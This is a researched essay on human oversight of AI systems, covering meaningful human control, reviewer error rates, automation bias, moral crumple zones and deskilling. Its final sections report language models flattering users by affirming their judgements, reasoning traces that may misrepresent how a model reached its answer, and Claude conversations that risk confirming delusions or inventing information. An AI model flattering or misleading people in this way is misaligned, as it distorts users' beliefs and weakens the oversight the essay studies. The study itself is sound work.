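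Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that no designer can guarantee good intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes them more likely.

### A triage system with a signature, and one without

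Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI system to decide how soon each patient sees a doctor. The system reads the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and assigns one of five priorities. A nurse has to sign every assignment before it takes effect.

She can change a priority, but the software recalculates the queue every ten minutes and restores its own answer, so her causal power is only apparent. Her screen shows a name and a colour, but not the readings or the kinds of patient the system tends to get wrong, so she has little epistemic access. A new patient appears every ninety seconds for twelve hours, and by the end of the shift she is pressing the button without taking in the name. She came to work with good intentions, but the hospital judges her on waiting times and requires a written report for each change. Sterz and colleagues warn that a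 duty to explain can backfire in this way, because people who expect to have no good explanation for overruling a system may leave its output alone.

The system also fails the tracking condition. Last month the senior doctors agreed that patients on chemotherapy who arrive with a fever should go first, but nobody in the hospital can enter this into the software, and the ranking has not changed.

Tracing fails because the necessary understanding is divided between people. The supplier's engineers know that they trained the system mostly on adults and that it underestimates how sick babies are, but they assume the nurses will notice. The hospital's managers accept that they are responsible but believe the system works for everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who accept responsibility for it but overestimate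 what it can do. Someone at the hospital signs every decision, but nobody has meaningful control. The person who signs can still be blamed, which is the kind of scapegoating that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to prevent by matching responsibility to authority and ability.

Now suppose nobody signs anything and the system orders the queue by itself. The department's doctors have decided which considerations should count. They have also decided that the system should pass children under two, pregnant women and anyone with a missing reading to a nurse instead of ranking them. The consultant who runs the department has tested the system on old cases, including some she picked to make it fail, and knows it is weak on elderly patients with few symptoms. She decided to use it and expects to answer for that decision.

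When the doctors agree on the rule about chemotherapy, she adds it the same afternoon, and the next chemotherapy patient with a fever goes to the front of the queue. The software records who made the change and why. She can alter the ranking or switch the system off. She sees each week how patients fared, has time set aside to study the results, and isn't paid according to how fast the queue moves. As far as an outsider can tell, her situation meets all the conditions.

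She controls how the system ranks patients, but that doesn't mean she controls tonight's ranking. If the system misjudges a man with a burst appendix at two in the morning, she may not learn of it until Thursday. Whether this kind of control is enough depends on how much harm one mistake can do before anyone notices. In an emergency department, there is a strong case for also letting a nurse move patients up the queue. The nurse would seldom use this power, but it would give her real control, which the power she used all day before did not.

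The consultant could also use her control badly. She could tell the system to put private patients first, and it would still track her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. A commander who, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war satisfies both of their conditions and is guilty of an unlawful attack. For the patient in the corridor, the well-run department could be another kindly master, since everything he needs depends on a consultant he has no means to check.

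### Whose reasons the system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system respond to human reasons but leave open whose reasons these are. They might be the operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so people can agree on the theory and still disagree about whether a given system is under control.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines three attempts to narrow this down. In one of them, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) holds that a system should track good reasons rather than whatever motivates its user. A self-driving car would then refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino, and Kozlovski doubts that a car should overrule its passenger's choice of destination, even when the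 choice is terrible. That would interfere with the passenger in the name of his own good, which is the danger Berlin saw in positive liberty.

The moral design domain avoids this by placing some matters, such as the passenger's destination, outside the car's remit. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a "proximity scale" that also ranks the reasons that remain. The system follows a person's immediate wishes unless they conflict with a more general aim. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually and the car lets her, but it takes over again when she fails to slow down for an obstacle, because safety is the more general aim.

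Kozlovski objects to all three because reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. Suppose one doctor is free and two patients are waiting. A man of 30 has a kidney stone and is in agony but not in danger, while a woman of 80 has mild chest discomfort that is probably nothing. An experienced doctor could reasonably see either of them first, and more information or computing power would not necessarily produce a right answer. A system that gives the patients scores of 61 and 58 hides the fact that either choice is reasonable. Kozlovski argues that exact weights of this kind may not correspond to anything, because there may be no common unit for measuring pain against a small risk of death.

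He mentions several ways out, all of which need more work. Designers could pick one precise interpretation of urgency and apply it consistently. They could have the system flag such cases for a person to decide, although a system that flagged half the queue would be little help. He also discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that a person facing such a choice can create a reason to prefer one option by committing herself to it. For triage, flagging seems best to medical staff and patients only if it is rare enough to be workable, but it lets the nurse decide the cases where her judgement makes the difference. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, applies tracking and tracing to software that advises doctors.

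Disagreement between people is a separate problem. The doctors may want to treat the sickest patients first while the managers want to empty the waiting room. A vote, a committee or a law has to settle this, because a theory of control can't determine whose reasons should prevail. If patients have no part in that process, they live under a rule they didn't help make, even if the system tracks the official reasons perfectly.

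### Whether tracing survives opaque models

Many AI systems are so opaque that even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a particular output. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says meaningful control requires people to understand how a system makes decisions. Read strictly, this would mean that people cannot meaningfully control opaque systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that people understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and Kozlovski says the theory is deliberately vague about whether this takes expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or just familiarity with how it usually behaves.

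The consultant could meet the weaker requirement with an opaque model. She knows from her tests that the system underrates elderly patients with few symptoms, even if nobody can explain why. But the wolf classifier also did well until someone thought to check the effect of snow. If she cannot see what the model responds to, she has to find out by varying the cases, and she will miss any factor she doesn't think to vary.

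Opacity is a bigger problem when someone has to answer for a single decision. Kozlovski discusses a thought experiment by Kevin Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly to blame for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know about it. He can explain the rejection only by saying that the system recommended it, and it would be unfair to treat the rejection as a sign of his own values.

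The usual remedy is to make systems give reasons for their outputs, but this is difficult in practice. Models that people can read directly take a lot of expertise and computing power to build. When a second model explains the first, its explanation may be plausible but wrong about what the first one did. The reasoning that language models write out before they answer can be misleading in the same way. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where education researchers noted that people are black boxes too. The researchers concluded that transparency should serve a purpose, such as helping someone make an informed decision, and is not valuable for its own sake.

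In his later book, Santoni de Sio says that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility. That seems right about the decision to use a system. The consultant can answer for adopting the triage software because she tested it, knew its weaknesses and could have refused it. The claim is less convincing when a patient asks why he waited four hours. If she can tell him only that the system is usually reliable, she hasn't explained his wait.

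### How much control is enough

Most of these writers treat control as a matter of degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that improving any of the four design properties gives people more control, and Sterz and colleagues use "effective" to mean effective enough for the situation. Neither group says how much is enough, and both think the answer depends on the context.

Part of tracking is easy to measure. The hospital could take 200 pairs of patient records that differ only in something that should affect priority, such as whether a patient with a fever is on chemotherapy, and count how often the system changes the priority as the doctors say it should. It could then count how often the priority changes across 200 pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's postcode. Suppose the system is right about 190 of the first set but changes its answer in 30 of the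 second. It usually takes chemotherapy into account correctly, but postcodes also affect its answers, which nobody intended. The test covers only the reasons that someone thought to write down, though, and the doctors still have to decide whether 30 in 200 is tolerable.

Measuring how much control a person has is harder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention research that uses information theory to quantify how far a person is causally responsible for an outcome, though the method relies on simplifying assumptions. Such a measure might show that the nurse's signature changes nothing, but it wouldn't show whether she understood what she was signing.

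Averaging a nurse's scores on the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues' account would hide her weakest condition, which limits how much the others help. If she can reorder the whole queue but knows nothing about the patients, her changes would be guesses, so it would be wrong to say she has half the control she needs.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. That is what patients care about, but it is a poor measure of whether people control the system in any one department. A year without a serious mistake may mean that the nurse caught the system's errors, or that the system made none and she was not paying attention. To find out which, the hospital would have to add known errors to the queue, with safeguards for the patients, and count how many she stops.

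## Human review of individual AI decisions

Many policies rely on people checking AI decisions one at a time, but this helps only if the reviewers correct more decisions than they wrongly overturn. Planting known errors in reviewers' work and counting how many they stop does not measure how often they overturn correct decisions. A reviewer who rejected every decision would stop all the planted errors.

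### What a reviewer does

Suppose the city benefits office brings its officials back to check the AI system's decisions, and the system, like any real one, makes mistakes. An official opens a claim and sees the claimant's form, a letter from a clinic and the words "refuse, 87% confident". The information on her screen limits which mistakes she can catch. If the system misread the letter, she can find the mistake by reading it herself, but she can't tell from the screen whether the clinic forgot to send a second letter.

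She then forms a view, and the order in which she reads the file and the refusal matters. If she reads the file first, she has her own conclusion to compare with the system's. Otherwise, she may read the file mainly to see why the system refused.

When she disagrees with the system, she has to decide whether to override it. The system is usually right, so she may well be the one who is mistaken. Like the triage nurse, she may also have to give written reasons for any change, while accepting the decision takes one click.

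An official who reviews an AI's decisions on claims learns little about how good her own judgement is. If she wrongly lets a refusal stand, she will probably hear about it only if the claimant appeals. If she wrongly overturns one, the office pays somebody who doesn't qualify and is unlikely to complain. The office learns little too, because, as Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, institutions observe and respond only to the errors that reviewers detect.

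### When review removes more errors than it adds

The official's task resembles that of a radar operator who has to tell aircraft from noise. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems of that kind, describes such a person with two rates. Say the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *h* of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

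*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An official who reviews them all and catches 40% of the errors corrects 20. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she introduces 19 new errors. The office has paid her to review 1,000 files, and the number of errors has fallen from 50 to 49. She might still feel useful, because she changed 39 decisions and was right about 20 of them.

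Dividing both sides by *p* × *f* shows that *h* must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as large as *f*. With an error rate of 5%, she has to be over 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. With an error rate of 1%, she has to be over 99 times as likely. So if the supplier improves the system until it makes only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, and the official carries on as before, she will correct 4 of them and wrongly overturn about 20 correct decisions. The office would end up with about 26 errors, compared with 10 from the system alone.

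Telling her to be more vigilant may not help. Signal detection theory separates how well she can tell right decisions from wrong ones and how suspicious she must be before she acts. An instruction to be tougher only lowers the level of suspicion at which she acts, which raises *h* and *f* together. In the simplest version of the theory, her suspicion follows a bell curve for correct decisions and another of the same width, with a higher average, for wrong ones. The official in the example has averages 1.8 standard deviations apart. If she keeps that ability and changes only how readily she overrules the system, the results for 1,000 claims are roughly these:

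| When she overrules | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct decisions spoiled (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong suspicion | 10 | 4 | 44 |
| As in the example | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| On slight suspicion | 30 | 58 | 78 |

The reviewer does best by overruling the AI less often. To catch more errors without overturning more correct decisions, she would need more skill or more information, which she might get if she could call the clinic.

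The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals, and the city considered refusing a person who qualifies five times as bad as paying one who doesn't, the same official would prevent harm equal to 100 wrong payments and cause harm equal to 19, so her work would clearly be worth paying for. The formula also works only when a decision has a correct answer. It can't score a nurse's decision to see the man with the kidney stone before the woman with chest discomfort if either choice was reasonable.

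### Automation bias

Reviewers often miss errors they would have avoided working alone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence or one's own better judgement. People with this bias may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it in front of them.

In a laboratory trial, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital measured how an AI system's diagnoses affected clinicians' accuracy. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined MRI scans of 200 knees, along with the patients' records, to judge whether a ligament had torn. They did this once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. With the AI's help, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Clinicians who did not specialise in sports medicine improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%.

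The trial's published results are detailed enough to calculate *h* and *f*. In every 1,000 readings with the AI's help, the AI was wrong in about 91. The clinicians gave the right answer in 61 of these, so *h* was about 67%. They gave a wrong answer in only about 6 of the 909 readings where the AI was right, so *f* was less than 1%. Together, the clinicians and the AI made about 36 errors per 1,000 readings, compared with 91 for the AI alone and 128 for the same clinicians without it.

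Even so, in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had got the answer right alone got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. These cases made up 45.5% of all remaining mistakes. The researchers had warned everyone beforehand not to rely completely on the system, especially when its confidence was low, and the screen showed that confidence in colour. The AI still misled clinicians more often than it corrected them over a range where its displayed confidence was only 25%. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that it had misled them. The trial differed from hospital practice because the clinicians had no patients to examine and only one injury to look for. Two of the researchers also worked for a medical AI company.

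*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The inexperienced group was therefore about as likely to spoil a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one, and reviewers like that introduce more errors than they fix whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The experimenters made up the suggestions, including the wrong ones, so the results show how people treat advice they think comes from AI, not how any real product performs.

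Officials sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes wrongly override them. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The paper compares these policies with research on how people behave. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and frequently treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

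Ben Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about police, because a judge who detains someone against the software's advice may be weighing something that the risk score leaves out, though that is a much less convincing explanation of the racial difference. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the clinicians in the knee trial corrected two thirds of the AI's errors. People can review AI well in some conditions, so it would be useful to know which ones.

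### When the AI is better than the reviewer

One condition for human review to improve AI decisions seems to be that the reviewer would do better than the AI if each worked alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare performance across different tasks. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

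The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, exceeding the people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these results are mostly about people deciding whether to accept an AI's output.

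Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the division with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People working alone were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI's help they reached 69%, which was still 4 points lower than if they had accepted every answer it gave. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help, 17 points higher than the AI alone.

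Vaccaro and colleagues think this probably happens because people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it. If so, review works least well where AI is most capable, which is also where organisations have most reason to use it. The knee trial was an exception, because the AI was somewhat more accurate than the average clinician and the combination still outperformed both. The pooled experiments also varied enormously, and comparing them cannot prove what caused the pattern.

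Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, although the second figure rests on only 171 results. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check, so the findings rest largely on AI output that people reviewed only lightly.

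These comparisons matter less where law or ethics rules out leaving a decision to software. In those cases, the alternative to a person using AI is a person working alone, and people do better on average with the AI's help. Human review can also give the claimant someone to argue with, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

### More text than anyone can check

An official can compare a yes-or-no decision with a file. Text from a language model takes longer to check, because an error could be anywhere in it and a fluent sentence can still be wrong. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked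 out where the AI tended to award points unjustly, or focused on borderline cases.

In Naito's formula, real review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time in that period. An office with 40 hours of reviewers' time a day can review 200 decisions at 12 minutes each. If the AI system starts producing 400 a day, the reviewers must either skip half of them or spend six minutes on each, and either way they catch a smaller share of the errors.

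When promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Academic reviewers seem to be short of time too. About one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented, even though made-up references are among the easier errors to check.

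If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they can't keep up by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review by making submitters wait longer when their work takes a lot of time to check. He concedes that nobody has calibrated this limit against real institutions, and that waiting has ethical drawbacks. His argument applies mainly where anyone can submit material, as with patents and court filings. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up, but supervisors of AI agents face a harder problem because agents can act faster than anyone can read.

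### The moral crumple zone

An official's name stays on a decision even if she had no real chance of getting it right. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage, and found that people could wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over the system. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner were in this position.

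The official in the worked example missed 30 errors. If one of those errors leaves a family without money for food, an investigator will find her approval on file, next to the evidence she should have noticed. The file won't show that she had only a few minutes for each decision, or that she had come to trust the system after seeing it get hundreds of them right. Some reviewers do deserve blame, such as one who had the time, information and power to intervene but clicked "accept" because he wanted to go home.

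Fear of blame can also change how people review decisions. An official who overturns a correct decision is clearly responsible for the mistake, whereas one who accepts a wrong decision can blame the system. If her managers see it that way, she has a reason to accept almost everything, which lowers *h* along with *f*. A judge may have the opposite incentive, because the public will blame him if he releases someone who then commits a crime, but will rarely find out if he detains someone who would have been harmless. This might explain part of the difference between the London police and the American judges, though it would not excuse either.

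Ben Green argues that human oversight policies make the problem worse. They reassure the public that somebody is checking, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. They also let suppliers and agencies shift blame for the harm onto frontline staff. He would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm for a given decision, and give evidence that the proposed review works. It could start only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. The benefits office would have to find out how many errors its officials catch and how many they add before relying on them, and the people who chose the system would have signed the justification for it.

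### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to counter automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* argues that people who have already committed to a judgement should comply less with a wrong assessment than people who start from it. Its experiment, inspired by RisCanvi, an automated system used in Spain, had people judge whether defendants were guilty. However, this method makes each case take longer, and a reviewer who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it even when the AI is correct, which raises *f*.

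A less demanding approach is to hide the AI's answer only where it is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee trial identified a range of uncertain outputs, covering 16 of the 200 scans, in which the AI did more harm than good to the clinicians' judgement. They estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis for those 16 would cut the number of times it misled a clinician from 132 to 77, and the number of times it corrected one only from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would fall by 8.6%. This was a simulation that reused the clinicians' earlier unassisted answers, and the researchers chose and tested the range on the same readings, so the real benefit might be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same idea for medical predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients, and reports that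 it can improve joint performance.

Independent judgement may also need protection over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its characteristic errors after they stopped using it, even though they could do the task well without help. A later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, reports that telling people the AI may be wrong makes them less likely to pick up its bias. Such warnings are worth giving because they take very little effort, but the clinicians in the knee trial had been warned too. Long use of AI can also weaken the skills that reviewers need, a larger problem that a warning cannot fix.

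AI explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that explanations gave clinicians little protection against a biased diagnostic model in a randomised survey across more than a dozen American states. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't show that the explanations caused the gain. Perhaps a written explanation helps people do a task without helping them notice when the AI is wrong, because an explanation for a wrong answer can be as persuasive as one for a right answer.

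### Better screens and better jobs

How carefully people check an AI's output depends partly on how their work is organised. *Check the box!*, a study of AI systems that help employers choose between job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked the output affected the quality of their decisions. It gives early evidence that employers have to consider both the software and how they organise the work.

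*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* describes eight tutors who reviewed 159 students' conversations with an AI assistant, each commenting on at least five conversations a week for three months. The tutors complained that the work was repetitive, that they had little contact with the students or each other, and that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting, and a tool for sharing examples with colleagues, which gave them a sense of community. The tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered.

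The researchers say that no interface could have fixed this, because the team used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to judge the comments' quality before students saw any changes. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the tutors could oversee the assistant while having almost no control over it. The study looked at how eight people experienced the work, so it can't show whether the new interface helped them catch more errors.

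Dividing the work differently might help more than improving the screen. In most of the decision experiments from before 2024, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three gave them separate parts of the task in advance. In the newer studies of generative AI, people and AI did better together when they divided the work. The benefits system could extract dates and amounts from the documents, for example, while the official judged whether the claimant's illness kept him from working. She would then contribute something the system couldn't, instead of guessing when it had gone wrong.

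### The people around the system

A reviewer who works alone also loses the help that professionals usually get from each other. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on human relationships than on the fit between one person and one machine. In her relational theory, professionals develop expertise by working with others, so their ability to oversee an AI system depends on their relations with colleagues, the system's developers, and the people their decisions affect.

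Relations with colleagues can suffer when an AI system sounds certain, because professionals have less reason to ask each other for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. A colleague is more likely to tell an official that they have misread the rules. Relations with developers matter because developers can remove the fault behind errors that reviewers can only correct one at a time. If the benefits officials keep finding that the system misreads letters from one clinic, talking to the supplier could prevent more errors than another year of checking.

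Banks proposes a theory but does not measure how many more errors a well-connected reviewer would catch. The tutors who valued sharing examples with each other give the theory some support. It also fits the most obvious weakness of review from a file, which is that the file may be incomplete. If the clinic never sent its second letter, the claimant may be the only person involved who knows about it, and a phone call to him could reveal an error that a reviewer could not find on the screen, however carefully they looked.

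## Keeping the skill and independent judgement that control requires

An official phones a claimant only if something in the file strikes her as odd. She learned what an ordinary file looks like by deciding claims herself, and she gets much less of that practice once an AI system decides them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation affects the people who operate largely automated factories and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators are expected to watch the system and take over when it fails, but automation makes them worse at both.

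An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-judged adjustments. After years of only watching an automated system, he overshoots and has to correct himself, so the output swings around its target, and he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is out of practice. His knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering an alarm has no time for this. Since the system handles everything routine, the operator takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong, and that requires more skill than ordinary work.

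Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The damage may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and that later supervisors would lack those skills. A benefits office would have the same problem once most of its officials had only ever seen claims with the system's answer attached.

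This problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose an official reviews 50 decisions a day. If the system is wrong once in 100 decisions, she comes across an error every two days. If it is wrong once in 10,000, she comes across about one a year, and has to recognise it after months of seeing only correct decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

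She was writing mainly about skill, but an official could keep her skill and lose the habit of using it, because accepting the system's answer is easier. The official could also continue to judge claims, but by standards she had absorbed from the system. The evidence for these losses varies a good deal.

### Skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The date of each examination then determined whether the system was on, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. That is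 a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, called the result a surprise and suspected over-reliance on AI, Fortune (2025) reported. But Poland also suspended its screening programme that winter, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the endoscope. Detection rates also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, whose change was small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand fell furthest, as they would if those earlier rates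 had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. The workload or the mix of patients may have lowered all the detection rates that winter. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI-assisted doctors with unaided doctors whose performance had already declined from using AI. Their data can't settle this, and they call for randomised crossover trials.

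Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. To rule out changes unrelated to AI, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that AI deskilled them. Their own explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor could presumably recover from such a lapse of attention much faster than from a loss of ability.

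AI use may do more harm to people who haven't yet learned a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained, though the effect varied with age and supervision. This is close to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, but it concerns schoolwork and doesn't show whether people who train with AI become worse supervisors of it.

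### The habit of judging for oneself

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they tested 1,372 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type is how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts if five machines take five minutes to make five parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100.

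Participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without ChatGPT got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

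The 80% figure overstates how far people surrendered, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the AI on only about half the puzzles, so if the whole drop came from those puzzles, the drop on them was about 27 points.

Using the AI was still a good bargain for anyone who only wanted right answers. If the AI is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in this experiment, their expected accuracy is

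71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 45.8 once *q* is above about 0.36, so access to the AI would improve people's results on average even if it were wrong more often than right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But an overseer's job is to catch the system's errors, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than if they had never seen its answer.

In another experiment, people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, compared with 20% in the control group. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it cannot show which helped.

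People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were more resistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that persuasion was most clearly linked to not enjoying such thinking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that AI advice discourages people from admitting ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. For an official, "I don't know" is often the right response to a difficult claim, because the claim then goes to somebody who can find out. The AI in that study was almost always wrong by design, though, and people may react differently to one that is usually right.

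These experiments show that people often fail to judge for themselves when an AI system offers an answer. They don't show that years of use weaken the habit of independent judgement, because they tested people in a single session of puzzles. The experiments in which people kept making a biased system's errors after they stopped using it come closer to showing a lasting effect.

### Values of one's own

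Under the tracking condition, people control a system only if it responds to their reasons. A system that gradually changed people's reasons to suit its own behaviour would appear to meet this condition, although nobody would be directing it any more.

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their values.

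Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or make up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent other people messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

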